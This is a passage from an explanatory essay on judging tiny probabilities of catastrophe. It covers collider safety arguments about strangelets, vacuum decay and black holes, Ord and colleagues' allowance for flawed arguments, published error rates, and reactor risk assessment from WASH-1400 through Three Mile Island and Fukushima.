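Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did the same thing with their assumed cross section of 2 barns. An undiscovered resonance between nitrogen nuclei would not have upset their conclusion, because they had already assumed that every collision causes a reaction. Bravo's yield was more than twice the prediction. That error is larger than LA-602's smallest safety factor, 1.6, so it would be unwise to rely on that factor alone. But the error is small compared with the sixteenfold gap between the assumed cross section and the measured peaks for other particles. Bravo's 15 megatons were also less than a thousandth of the energy needed to heat the air to the dangerous temperature. However, a wide margin protects only against errors in the process that the analyst has considered, so exaggerating the cross section can't rule out a mode of burning that nobody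 has thought of.

### Strangelets and the cosmic-ray argument

Collider reviewers had a harder task, because they had to rule out dangers from particles that may not exist. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) traces the controversy over Brookhaven's heavy-ion collider, RHIC, to physicist Frank Wilczek's 1999 reply to a letter in *Scientific American*. Wilczek was trying to calm fears about black holes, but he also brought up strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet might attract nuclei, absorb them and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth.

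Wilczek then co-wrote *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, which lists four conditions for a disaster: strange matter must be stable in bulk, small lumps of it must last long enough to grow, their stable form must have a negative charge, and the collider must be able to make them. He and his colleagues considered each one unlikely. They also pointed to the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. Over the Moon's lifetime, cosmic rays have caused about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on its surface, at energies matching those of an older Brookhaven accelerator, without turning it into strange matter.

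This comparison has the same weakness as the one for the LHC, in that the products of cosmic-ray and collider collisions can differ in speed. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, point out that a fast strangelet made by a cosmic ray would almost certainly break up before it could stop, whereas one made in RHIC's head-on collisions might emerge almost at rest and survive. The Moon could therefore have survived cosmic rays even if RHIC were dangerous.

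Dar and colleagues looked instead for head-on collisions in nature, which happen when two cosmic rays meet in space. Their argument runs as follows:

1. They estimated how often two heavy nuclei of nearly equal energy meet almost head-on. They assumed that only the heaviest nuclei, at RHIC's energy or above, can make a strangelet.
2. Slow strangelets from these collisions would stay in the surrounding gas and build up over ten billion years. Some would end up in new stars.
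3. A strangelet would consume its star and release at least as much energy as a supernova.
4. Stars in a typical galaxy explode as supernovae about five times in a thousand years. Dar and colleagues assumed that astronomers would notice if strangelets added half as many again.
5. The chance of a dangerous strangelet must then be below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. RHIC's planned 20 billion collisions a year give a ceiling of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year.

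If strangelets consume stars very slowly, the upper limit can be a hundred times higher. The argument could also fail entirely, as *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* explains. A strangelet that lasted a little over a ten-millionth of a second would decay in space long before it reached a star, but one made at RHIC might still have time to do damage. Wilczek and his colleagues therefore relied on theory for their conclusion.

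The same method gives a much weaker result for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), because cosmic rays with enough energy are rarer. Dar and colleagues calculated that the margin would shrink by a factor of about 53,000, which raises the upper limit on the risk to roughly one in ten thousand a year. The limit is higher because the argument rules out less, not because the LHC is more dangerous. Ellis and colleagues later used measurements from RHIC to strengthen the case for the LHC's safety. These suggested that strangelet production depends on the temperature and on the net density of protons and neutrons in the collision. That density falls as the energy rises, so the LHC should make fewer strangelets than RHIC, if any.

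### When nobody could have seen the disaster

Vacuum decay is a harder case. Some physicists have speculated that empty space is not in its lowest-energy state, and that a violent collision could start a bubble of lower-energy vacuum. The bubble would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Piet Hut and Martin Rees calculated in 1983 that cosmic rays have caused about 10⁴⁷ collisions like RHIC's in the part of the universe from which a bubble could have reached us. RHIC was expected to cause about 2 × 10¹¹ over its lifetime. The Brookhaven reviewers divided the second number by the first and put the chance of disaster below 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

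The division has the problem that Tegmark and Bostrom raised about using survival as evidence, because a vacuum decay bubble would kill its observers at the moment they could first see it. Most of the other proposed disasters would leave evidence. If Mars had become a black hole, astronomers on Earth could still see that it had gone. Vacuum decay is the exception, so it needs Tegmark and Bostrom's limit of one catastrophe per billion years, which is based on the Earth's formation date.

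In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent objects that the Earth's formation date is no evidence about the risk if a catastrophe can destroy a planet only after it has formed. He is right about asteroids and strangelets, but a vacuum bubble destroys a region of space whether or not planets have formed there. In the extended version of their paper, where they thank Kent and others for spotting loopholes, Tegmark and Bostrom rely on the Earth's age only for vacuum decay.

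Kent's second objection is to Tegmark and Bostrom's figure for accelerators. They assumed that nature would trigger such disasters at least a thousand times as often as accelerators, and so lowered their limit to 10⁻¹² a year. Kent replies that the ratio is only ten on the Brookhaven reviewers' most conservative assumptions, which would give a limit of 10⁻¹⁰. Hut and Rees's count implies a far larger ratio than either for vacuum decay, so the correction works for vacuum decay, which is the case that needs it. The figure of 10⁻¹² is much less secure as a limit for every kind of accelerator disaster.

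### Black holes that refuse to decay

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, worked out the dense-star argument that CERN's reviewers used against microscopic black holes. It is the last of several defences, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have failed:

1. The black hole should decay. Colliding particles can make one only if it can turn back into ordinary particles, and no conservation law forbids this. Its expected lifetime is about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.
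2. If it doesn't decay, it will probably have an electric charge, because the quarks that made it do. Matter slows charged objects down, so cosmic rays would already have left many such black holes inside the Earth and the Sun, and both have survived.
3. If it is somehow both stable and neutral, its growth depends on the distance below which extra dimensions make gravity stronger. If that distance is less than about 200 ångströms (20 billionths of a metre), even the fastest possible growth would take longer than the Sun will last.
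4. If the distance is greater, similar black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside white dwarfs. Even the slowest possible growth would have destroyed these stars too soon to fit their observed ages. This rules out any distance above about 15 ångströms.

The last two defences overlap between 15 and 200 ångströms, so either limit could be off by a factor of about ten without leaving a gap. Giddings and Mangano also assumed that cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei, which is the least favourable case. A heavy nucleus divides its energy among many protons and neutrons, so it would make fewer black holes and provide a weaker test.

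The defences are not fully independent, because two of them rely on the same knowledge of cosmic rays. Mangano was also one of CERN's reviewers, so the paper and the review shouldn't count as separate opinions.

### Reviews written to reassure

Critics have questioned whether the collider reviewers wanted to find the truth or calm the public. CERN's management commissioned the 2008 review, and four of its five authors worked in CERN's theory division. Kent complains that laboratories choose the scientists who assess them, and warns that people may reasonably see the results as public relations.

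Kent's best evidence is the way physicists described their numbers. The first version of the RHIC review said that an upper bound of about one in ten thousand left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, although their bound allowed a high chance of destroying the Earth in that time. Kent multiplied their ten-year bound, 2 × 10⁻⁸, by six billion people and got up to 120 expected deaths. The weakest bound in the revised RHIC review, 10⁻⁵, gives up to 60,000. These figures show that the bounds alone were not reassuring, although the real risk may have been zero.

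After Kent's criticism, the RHIC authors removed the reassuring descriptions and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent believed the US government had approved the collider partly based on the original version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

A motive to reassure does not make an argument wrong. Kent found these faults by reading the calculations, and anyone else could have done the same. Motives can also conflict. Dar and colleagues found RHIC safe even though they worked at CERN, which, Johnson notes in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), could well have benefited from a delay at RHIC. But CERN was planning heavy-ion experiments of its own, so they also had a motive to reassure.

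Reviewers' motives are more useful as a guide to where to look for faults. Reviewers who want to reassure may get the physics right and still describe a weak bound as a strong one, or leave out a doubt. LA-602 was a secret report for other scientists and ended by asking for more work, whereas the RHIC review was written for a worried public and found no reason for delay. Secrecy may not fully explain the difference, since a military project was also less likely to lose its funding.

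### Checking a bounding argument

Readers who can't redo the physics can put these questions to the authors, or to a specialist with no stake in the answer:

1. What exactly does the argument rule out? A proof that the atmosphere won't burn says nothing about fallout.
2. Which quantities are unknown, and have the authors set each one at its most dangerous value? The dangerous direction can change within an argument, as it does for black holes, which must grow quickly in the Earth but slowly in a star.
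3. Is the margin larger than the errors that specialists in this field have made before? If they have missed by a factor of two, a margin of 1.6 is too small without other protection.
4. If the argument relies on natural events, how do they differ from the experiment, and would anyone have survived to notice a disaster?
5. If there are several arguments, do they share data, theory or authors? It helps to set the strongest one aside and see whether the others still support the conclusion.
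6. Is the number a ceiling on the risk, an estimate of it, or the most that somebody was willing to accept?
7. Does the argument cover the machine that people now want to build? Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV*, redid the black-hole analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.
8. Who has looked for mistakes in the theory, the model and the arithmetic? Worst-case inputs are no protection against these, and the chance of such a mistake, as Ord and colleagues argue in *Probing the Improbable*, can be far larger than the risk that the authors calculated.

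## Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong

An analyst who puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion is relying on a chain of reasoning, and the figure holds only if the reasoning is right. Among a billion arguments that looked equally good, many would have hidden flaws. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg start from this observation in *Probing the Improbable*, and their argument has four steps:

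1. The reported figure is the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound.
2. The argument may be unsound. Its authors can't fully allow for this themselves, because the allowance would need a further argument, which could also be wrong.
3. Disaster could happen whether or not the argument is sound, so the full probability has to cover both cases.
4. When the reported figure is very small, the case where the argument is unsound can contribute most of the total.

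The third step gives a formula:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

X is the disaster, and A is the statement that the argument is sound. P(X|A), the probability of X given A, is the figure in the report. P(not A) is the chance of argument failure, meaning that the theory, model or calculation behind the estimate is wrong, and P(A) is one minus P(not A). P(X|not A) is the chance of disaster if the argument has failed. It is usually well below one, because a bad argument for safety doesn't make an activity dangerous.

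Suppose the report gives one in a billion, and a reader puts both the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw at one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Other inputs give these totals:

| Reported risk | Chance of a flaw | Chance of disaster given a flaw | Total risk |
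|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

Making the reported risk a thousand times smaller leaves the total unchanged. The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed matters most, because reasonable people can disagree about it by many powers of ten. In the last row, the reported risk is so large that a possible flaw makes no practical difference, so nobody needs this method for everyday risks.

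A claim that disaster is impossible sets P(X|A) to zero but doesn't change the rest of the sum. An extremely small figure likewise affects only P(X|A). Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes a talk in which Mangano, who co-wrote the dense-star argument about black holes, gave a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that one particular white dwarf would have survived if the LHC could make dangerous black holes. If the astrophysics had a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were only one in a billion, the total risk would still be about 10⁻¹³.

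### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into three parts. To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer needs a theory of gravity, a model (which bodies to include, with their positions, speeds and masses) and a calculation of their paths. The theory and model only have to be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. Newton's theory is good enough for an asteroid but not for an electron in an atom. The chance that the whole argument is sound is then

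P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

where T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculation is correct. The model's chances depend on the theory, but someone can do the sums correctly on a bad model, so P(C) stands alone.

Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory. He based it on the planet's loss of heat, before anyone knew that radioactivity supplies more. Ord and colleagues cite Castle Bravo as a failure of the model, but they rely on the lithium-7 explanation that Bates and Chadwick have since rejected. Their better example is the RHIC collider, which Brookhaven had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the problem with using survival as evidence of its safety. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 to a failure of calculation, because a contractor's software used imperial units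 and NASA's expected metric ones.

An argument's theory, model and calculation each need a separate check. A colleague who repeats a calculation can catch a slip in the arithmetic but will reproduce any error in the theory. If the theory has a 0.1% chance of being inadequate and the model and the calculation each have a 1% chance of being wrong, the argument has a 2.1% chance of a flaw, and removing every error from the calculation would only lower that to 1.1%.

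The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain a mistake. Dar and colleagues took about 30 steps to reach their limit of two in a billion a year on the risk of disaster from strangelets at RHIC. If each step has an independent one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one flaw is 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3%. Ord and colleagues conclude that this easily overshadows the limit. But the 0.3% is only the chance of a flaw. To compare it with the limit, a reader has to multiply it by the chance of disaster given a flaw. The product exceeds two in a billion only if that chance is above about one in 1.5 million.

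### How often published work is wrong

Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics on calculation errors in risk assessments, so they used error rates from other work, including the rate at which journals retract (formally withdraw) papers. Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues (2007), in *How many scientific papers should be retracted?*, found a rate of about 6 in 100,000 in a biomedical database. They estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

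Only some retractions are due to mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite a study that attributed 62% of retractions from 1982 to 2002 to unintentional error, but later figures are much lower. *Can tweets be used to detect problems early with scientific papers?* cites a 2012 study that attributed 21.3% of 2,047 retractions to error and 67.4% to misconduct. *Retractions in Rheumatology* attributes 14.9% to data errors without misconduct. Counting only honest errors, using the 2012 study's figure, would cut the range to between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 500. But fraud also makes an argument unsound, and fraud or suspected fraud accounted for another 43.4% of the 2012 sample, so the original range needs only a modest reduction.

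Journals also fail to retract many flawed papers. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* cites a study of more than 17,000 publications that readers had reported on the website PubPeer. Journals corrected only 21.5% of them. Some of the complaints were presumably wrong, but probably not nearly four-fifths of them.

Hospital drug doses also show how often people make mistakes when they have strong reason to be careful. Across several studies, a median of about 5% of drug administrations involved an error. Between 15% and 40% of those errors concerned the dose, so 1–2% of doses were wrong. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts are more careful than hospital staff, but not vastly more, and settle on a rate of one mistake per thousand simple calculations. At that rate, a 30-step argument has a 3% chance of containing a mistake. The one-in-a-thousand rate is partly a guess, and a nurse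 can give a wrong dose by misreading a chart as well as by bad arithmetic.

García-Berthou and Alcaraz (2004), in *Incongruence between test statistics and P values in medical papers*, used other numbers printed in papers to recalculate their p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. They checked 244 results from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, and about 11% of the published p-values didn't match. Most of the mismatches were probably rounding or copying errors. Only one of the 27 they could assess would have changed a significant result into a non-significant one, which is about 0.4% of all the results they checked. For psychology, *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* reports that 9.7% of p-values were inconsistent and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent, meaning that the correct value would change the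 conclusion.

Physicists also make large errors. Bailey compared pairs of particle-physics measurements and found that 2.4% differed by more than five times their combined standard uncertainty, which should almost never happen. For the properties of stable particles, which are easier to study, the share was still 0.7%.

### Applying these rates to a safety report

Johnson applies these error rates to the LHC and suggests a one in 10 or one in 100 chance that its safety assessment was in error. One in 10 is too pessimistic for this purpose, because it comes from errors in journal p-values, and most of those errors did not change the papers' conclusions.

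The chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw must refer to the same kind of flaw. Suppose 10% of safety reports contain a flaw, but only one flaw in a hundred is fatal, meaning that it invalidates the case for safety. The chance of a fatal flaw is then one in a thousand. If the chance of disaster given a fatal flaw is also one in a thousand, the chance of a disaster from such a flaw is one in a million. Multiplying the 10% by the same one in a thousand would give one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times too high.

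A reviewed safety report should be more reliable than an average paper in some respects. More people check it, and if its margin is wide, a small error may not change the conclusion. But its authors often want a particular answer, and nobody can test its main conclusion by experiment. Mistakes can also stay hidden until conditions become extreme. Ord and colleagues mention a bug in a search routine in the standard Java library that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very long lists.

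Review catches fewer mistakes than one might hope. In 2007, a magnet built for the LHC exploded during a test because of a design fault. Johnson quotes the director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that made the magnet, as "dumbfounded" that engineers had missed a simple balance of forces in the design and then in four reviews. Systematic reviews, which pool earlier studies by a set procedure, also contain errors. *Verifying the accuracy of statistical significance testing in Campbell Collaboration systematic reviews* found a gross inconsistency in 2 of 24 reviews (8.3%), compared with 12.9% of psychology papers. With so few reviews, that difference could easily be due to chance.

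For a carefully reviewed report, it is reasonable to start by assuming a chance of between one in a thousand and one in a hundred that a flaw destroys its support for the conclusion. This range is a judgement based on imperfect comparisons. The figure should be lower for a short argument that has a wide margin and that outsiders have recalculated. Ord and colleagues used one in ten thousand for the LHC, purely for the sake of argument, and anyone who wants to go below that should explain why.

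### The chance of disaster if the argument fails

An argument can be wrong even when its conclusion is right. García-Berthou and Alcaraz also claimed that the last digits of statistics in *Nature* were unevenly distributed, which they took as a sign of careless rounding. Jeng (2006), in *Error in statistical tests of error in statistical tests*, showed that they had used an invalid test. Readers had accessed their paper more than 25,000 times before anyone pointed this out. Phillips, MacLehose and Kaufman (2008), in *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, then collected more p-values and found that the last digits were uneven, but probably because of selective publication and reporting rather than careless rounding.

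When a technology has a track record, we can use it to estimate P(X|not A). Suppose a report puts the chance of a dangerous leak from a new laboratory at one in 100 million a year, while similar laboratories have had one leak per thousand years of operation. If the report is worthless, the reader has only the historical rate of one in a thousand a year. A 1% chance that the report is worthless therefore raises the total risk to about one in 100,000 a year, a thousand times the reported figure.

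Where there is no record to go on, people can push the estimated chance of disaster given a flaw up or down. Suppose the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand. An optimist who puts the chance of disaster given a flaw at one in a billion adds one in a trillion to the reported risk, while a pessimist who puts it at one in ten adds one in ten thousand. Someone who finds one in a thousand and one in a billion equally plausible should average them, which gives about one in 2,000, or half the higher estimate. Analysts therefore need good reason to be confident that the chance is tiny, and pointing out that it might be is not enough.

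Ord and colleagues accept that nobody has much idea how likely the LHC would be to cause a disaster if the safety argument were flawed. They illustrate the difficulty with a limit of 1,000 expected deaths among 6.5 billion people. If the chance of a flaw is one in ten thousand, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They think it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

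They are right to ask for the argument, but it may be easier to supply than they suggest, because other obstacles to disaster would remain even if the safety report were wrong. In current theory, for example, the LHC can make black holes only if space has extra dimensions, and nobody knows whether it does. A physicist who thought the chance of suitable dimensions was only 0.1%, even if the report were wrong, would have to put the chance of a black-hole disaster in that case at 0.1% or less. That estimate could also be wrong, but other physicists can examine it.

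Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about an argument can lower a middling probability as easily as raise it, but that if the reported figure is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. This reasoning applies when the figure is an estimate of the risk. If it is an upper bound, the actual risk may be far lower even if the argument fails, and adding a pessimistic guess only produces another upper bound.

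### Dropping a pencil

The method may seem to forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a related worry called "Pascal's mugging". If tiny probabilities matter, someone could rule out almost any activity by claiming that it might cause a large enough disaster.

Ord and colleagues answer that a falling pencil could not plausibly destroy the world, and that holding on to it seems just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel. This is a good answer, and it adds a condition that the formula lacks. There must be some reason to think disaster is more likely if people act than if they don't. The LHC's critics could meet this condition, because published theories allowed for the possibility that the collider would make black holes. Johnson makes a similar point about a physicist who told reporters that the collider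 had a tiny chance of making dragons. Quantum mechanics gives almost any event a tiny chance of happening, but the critics were worried about what this particular machine might do.

The condition doesn't settle every case, because an inventive critic can think of a mechanism for almost anything. It helps to ask whether specialists who expect no disaster still accept that the mechanism is consistent with what they know. Ord and colleagues' method can also give bad answers if the probabilities used in it are bad, and decision theory doesn't supply those probabilities. They therefore go too far in saying that the method could mislead only if decision theory itself were flawed.

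Ord and colleagues point out that their argument applies to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take reported figures at face value. In the original example, the risk is then 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the reported risk. So even serious doubt about the method removes only part of the correction. But this allowance does not protect against bad inputs. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is really one in a billion, the correction almost disappears, even though the method is sound.

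### Adding a second argument

A second argument that would fail for different reasons can greatly reduce doubt about a conclusion, though nobody can remove it all. The table below assumes that each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and that if all of them are flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. In the last two rows, the arguments share an assumption that has a 0.5% chance of being wrong.

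| Arguments for safety | Chance that all fail | Risk this adds |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Two, fully independent | 0.01% | 1 in 10 million |
| Two, with a shared assumption | 0.5% | 1 in 200,000 |
| Three, with a shared assumption | 0.5% | 1 in 200,000 |

An independent second argument cuts the risk by a factor of 100, but one that shares the first argument's assumption only halves it. A third argument with the same assumption adds almost nothing. Even the factor of 100 may be optimistic. If two independent arguments for safety both turned out to be wrong, that would itself be a reason to worry, so the chance of disaster might then be higher than one in a thousand.

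Full independence is rare. Bailey notes that scientists can never change all the apparatus, methods, theory and researchers between one measurement and the next. For five years, physicists measuring the mass of a particle called the Z boson at LEP, an earlier collider at CERN, didn't know that current leaking from a nearby railway was disturbing the accelerator's magnetic field. Repeating the measurement on the same machine would not have removed the fault.

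### Reading a very small probability

A reader who meets a figure such as one in a billion can work through these steps:

1. Find out what the figure assumes, and whether it is an estimate or a ceiling.
2. Look for a record that tests it. Lottery odds can be smaller than one in a million and still deserve trust, because the process is simple and people have repeated it many times. If the analysis also predicts smaller, more frequent accidents, compare the prediction with what has happened.
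3. Estimate the chance of a fatal flaw. Start between one in a thousand and one in a hundred, raise it for a long or novel argument, and lower it if other people have reproduced the result by their own methods.
4. Estimate the chance of disaster as if nobody had written the report. Use the record of similar activities or, if there is none, list the conditions that would all have to hold. Write down a high and a low value, with the reason for each.
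5. Multiply the two estimates. If even the high result is far below the reported figure, that figure can stand. If the low result is far above it, stop using the reported figure.
6. Work backwards from the largest risk that the decision-maker will accept. If that is one in ten million and the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below one in ten thousand. Ask the authors what evidence supports that.
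7. If they have none, ask for another argument that shares as few assumptions as possible with the first. A more precise version of the same calculation won't help.

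## Estimating rare failures of complex systems

No bounding argument can show that a nuclear reactor's core won't melt, because physics allows it to. Engineers have to estimate how often meltdowns will happen, but very few have occurred. Probabilistic risk assessment therefore starts from failures that are common enough to count, such as a pump that doesn't start.

### From a failed pump to a melted core

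The analyst works through five steps:

1. Pick an initiating event, such as a loss of normal cooling, and estimate how often it happens.
2. Draw an event tree of what could follow. The tree branches wherever a safety system or an operator could work or fail, and each path ends in either a safe shutdown or damage.
3. Draw a fault tree for each safety system, working backwards from its failure to the possible causes. Any one of the causes joined by an "or" gate is enough to produce the failure, while causes joined by an "and" gate must all occur.
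4. Find or estimate how often each part fails and how often people make each mistake.
5. Multiply the probabilities along each damaging path, then add up the paths.

Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling once every ten years. Two emergency pumps should then start, and either can cool the core alone. If both fail, the operators try to connect a backup supply, and one attempt in ten fails.

Each pump fails if its motor doesn't start (6 times in 1,000), its valve sticks (3 in 1,000) or it has no electricity (1 in 1,000). These causes meet at an "or" gate, so their probabilities add up to about 1 in 100. The pumps meet at an "and" gate. If they fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000, and the yearly chance of a melted core is 0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.1, or one in a million.

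Now suppose both pumps draw on the same power supply. Each still fails 1 time in 100, but a power failure, which happens 1 time in 1,000, stops both. The chance that both fail is now about 0.001 + 0.009², nearly eleven times what it would be if they failed independently. When a single event disables several parts at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

| Design | Chance that all pumps fail | Yearly chance of a melted core |
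|---|---|---|
| Two pumps, separate power | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Two pumps, shared power | about 1 in 900 | about 1 in 90,000 |
| Three pumps, separate power | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| Three pumps, shared power | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Two pumps, separate power, and a flood every 10,000 years that disables everything | 1 in 10,000, but certain in a flood | about 1 in 10,000 |

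A third pump makes the plant a hundred times safer if the pumps have separate power supplies, but cuts the risk by only about 7% if they share one. The flood is very rare, but it raises the risk a hundredfold because it causes the loss of cooling and disables every defence against that loss. An analyst could measure every pump's failure rate perfectly and still miss these shared causes of failure.

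### The Reactor Safety Study

According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, researchers at Brookhaven calculated in 1957 that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. The US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). It admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

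In 1972 the commission began a much more thorough study under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. About 60 people worked on it over three years, and by the time they finished, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken it over. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. It gave its probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five either way, which makes the range one in 4,000 to one in 100,000.

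The team expected most core melts to kill nobody outside the plant, because the containment building and the soil beneath it would trap most of the radioactivity, even after the core had melted through the floor. They wrote in the summary that a hundred reactors were no more likely than a meteorite to kill 1,000 people.

That comparison counted only people who would die soon after an accident. For accidents with a chance of about one in a million per reactor-year, the team's figures imply fewer than ten early deaths but about 170 extra cancers a year, most of them over a few decades. The summary gave the cancer figures several pages after the charts that compared reactors with other dangers, so a reader who stopped at the charts would have missed nearly all the expected harm.

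A later NRC history reports that some officials had wanted to use fault trees to prove that reactors were safe, and that the team had limited data and presented its low probabilities with more confidence than they deserved.

### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the calculations so strongly that the NRC appointed an outside group, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review them. The group included past critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the method sound but the error ranges "greatly understated". They couldn't say by how much, or even whether the central estimate was too high or too low.

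Reviewers found that Rasmussen's team had handled common-cause failures poorly, which probably lowered its risk estimate, and had given operators no credit for improvising, which raised it. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama showed both effects. It burned through cables that served several safety systems, and the operators used pumps meant for other jobs to keep the core covered with water.

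Lewis and colleagues also doubted that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added as little to the risk as the study claimed. Fires are particularly hard to represent in an event tree, because they vary in size and in how quickly people put them out, while each branch allows only success or failure. A real plant also has perhaps billions of possible paths, so analysts must decide which ones to leave out. Rasmussen's team thought they were unlikely to have overlooked anything important, but Lewis and colleagues wanted analysts to show that the missing paths matter little.

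Outsiders had struggled to check any of this because they couldn't follow a calculation through the report. The NRC's staff had also defended at least one calculation that Lewis and colleagues called indefensible.

*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, by the consulting firm Science Applications, Inc., drew on earlier reviews by the electricity industry's research institute. It concluded that the safety study's mean result was probably 12 times too high and that its error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. Critics and defenders of the study therefore disagreed about its central estimate but agreed that its results were less precise than claimed.

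### Three Mile Island and the world record

Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, human errors and transients (disturbances that force a reactor to shut down) contributed substantially to the risk. Lewis and colleagues considered this one of the study's most useful results and complained that the NRC's research and inspections did not reflect it.

In March 1979, six months after the review, all three occurred together at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down. A relief valve opened and then stuck open, letting coolant escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Nobody outside the plant died as an immediate result, which is what the study had predicted for most core melts. The containment building held up better than predicted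 because the molten fuel never reached its floor.

Rasmussen's team had therefore identified the right kind of accident and its likely toll outside the plant. Their estimate of its frequency is harder to judge. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the team's rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years implies about one melt so far. Three major accidents have destroyed five cores: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011.

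Counting each melted core separately gives one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, and counting each accident once gives one accident per 6,700. The first rate is more useful for judging how often a reactor melts down, and the second is more useful to a government planning for emergencies. For testing the estimate, Fukushima should count once, because the same tsunami caused all three meltdowns.

People also disagree about which reactors belong in the comparison. The total includes Chernobyl, a Soviet design that the study didn't cover, but leaves out early prototypes such as Fermi 1, near Detroit, where some of the fuel melted in 1966. The fairest test may be American power reactors of the type Rasmussen studied, which have had one core melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years.

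All of these rates are higher than the study's central estimate but within its range. If the true rate were one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, there would still be a 22% chance of at least one melt in 5,000 reactor-years, so the American record can't show that the estimate was wrong. The record does count against the claim that the study was much too pessimistic, because a rate 12 times lower would have given only about a 2% chance of a melt.

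### The wave at Fukushima

In the 1960s, Fukushima's designers planned for a tsunami about 3 metres high, based on a wave that reached the region after the 1960 earthquake in Chile. By 2002 the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had raised the figure to 5.7 metres. Both figures depended on assumptions about where large earthquakes could happen, which left out a very large one just offshore from the plant.

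A Japanese government panel had concluded in 2002 that such an earthquake could strike anywhere along the offshore trench. Geologists had also found sand that a great tsunami had left far inland in 869. When TEPCO's engineers applied the panel's conclusion in 2008, they calculated a wave of 15.7 metres. TEPCO's managers treated this figure as hypothetical, asked an engineering society to study the question, and built no new defences in the meantime.

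The wave that hit on 11 March 2011 was about 14 to 15 metres high, and the main reactor buildings stood only about 10 metres above the sea. The earthquake had already cut off outside power. The water then disabled most of the emergency generators, along with switchboards and batteries, so the generators, like the pumps in the last row of the table, did not fail independently.

The mistake was to treat a few centuries of records as a guide to the largest possible wave, so better data on generators would not have helped. TEPCO had a calculation that pointed to the danger, and the company could have moved some generators and switchboards to higher ground without knowing exactly how likely the wave was.

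### What a clean record can prove

Records without failures also mislead people. If a system has probability p of failing in each independent trial, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of approximately 3/n on the chance of failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

When Lewis and colleagues wrote, the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. That record could show only that the rate was below about one in 100 per reactor-year. The study's estimate was 200 times lower, and the case for any rate below one in 100 depended entirely on the model.

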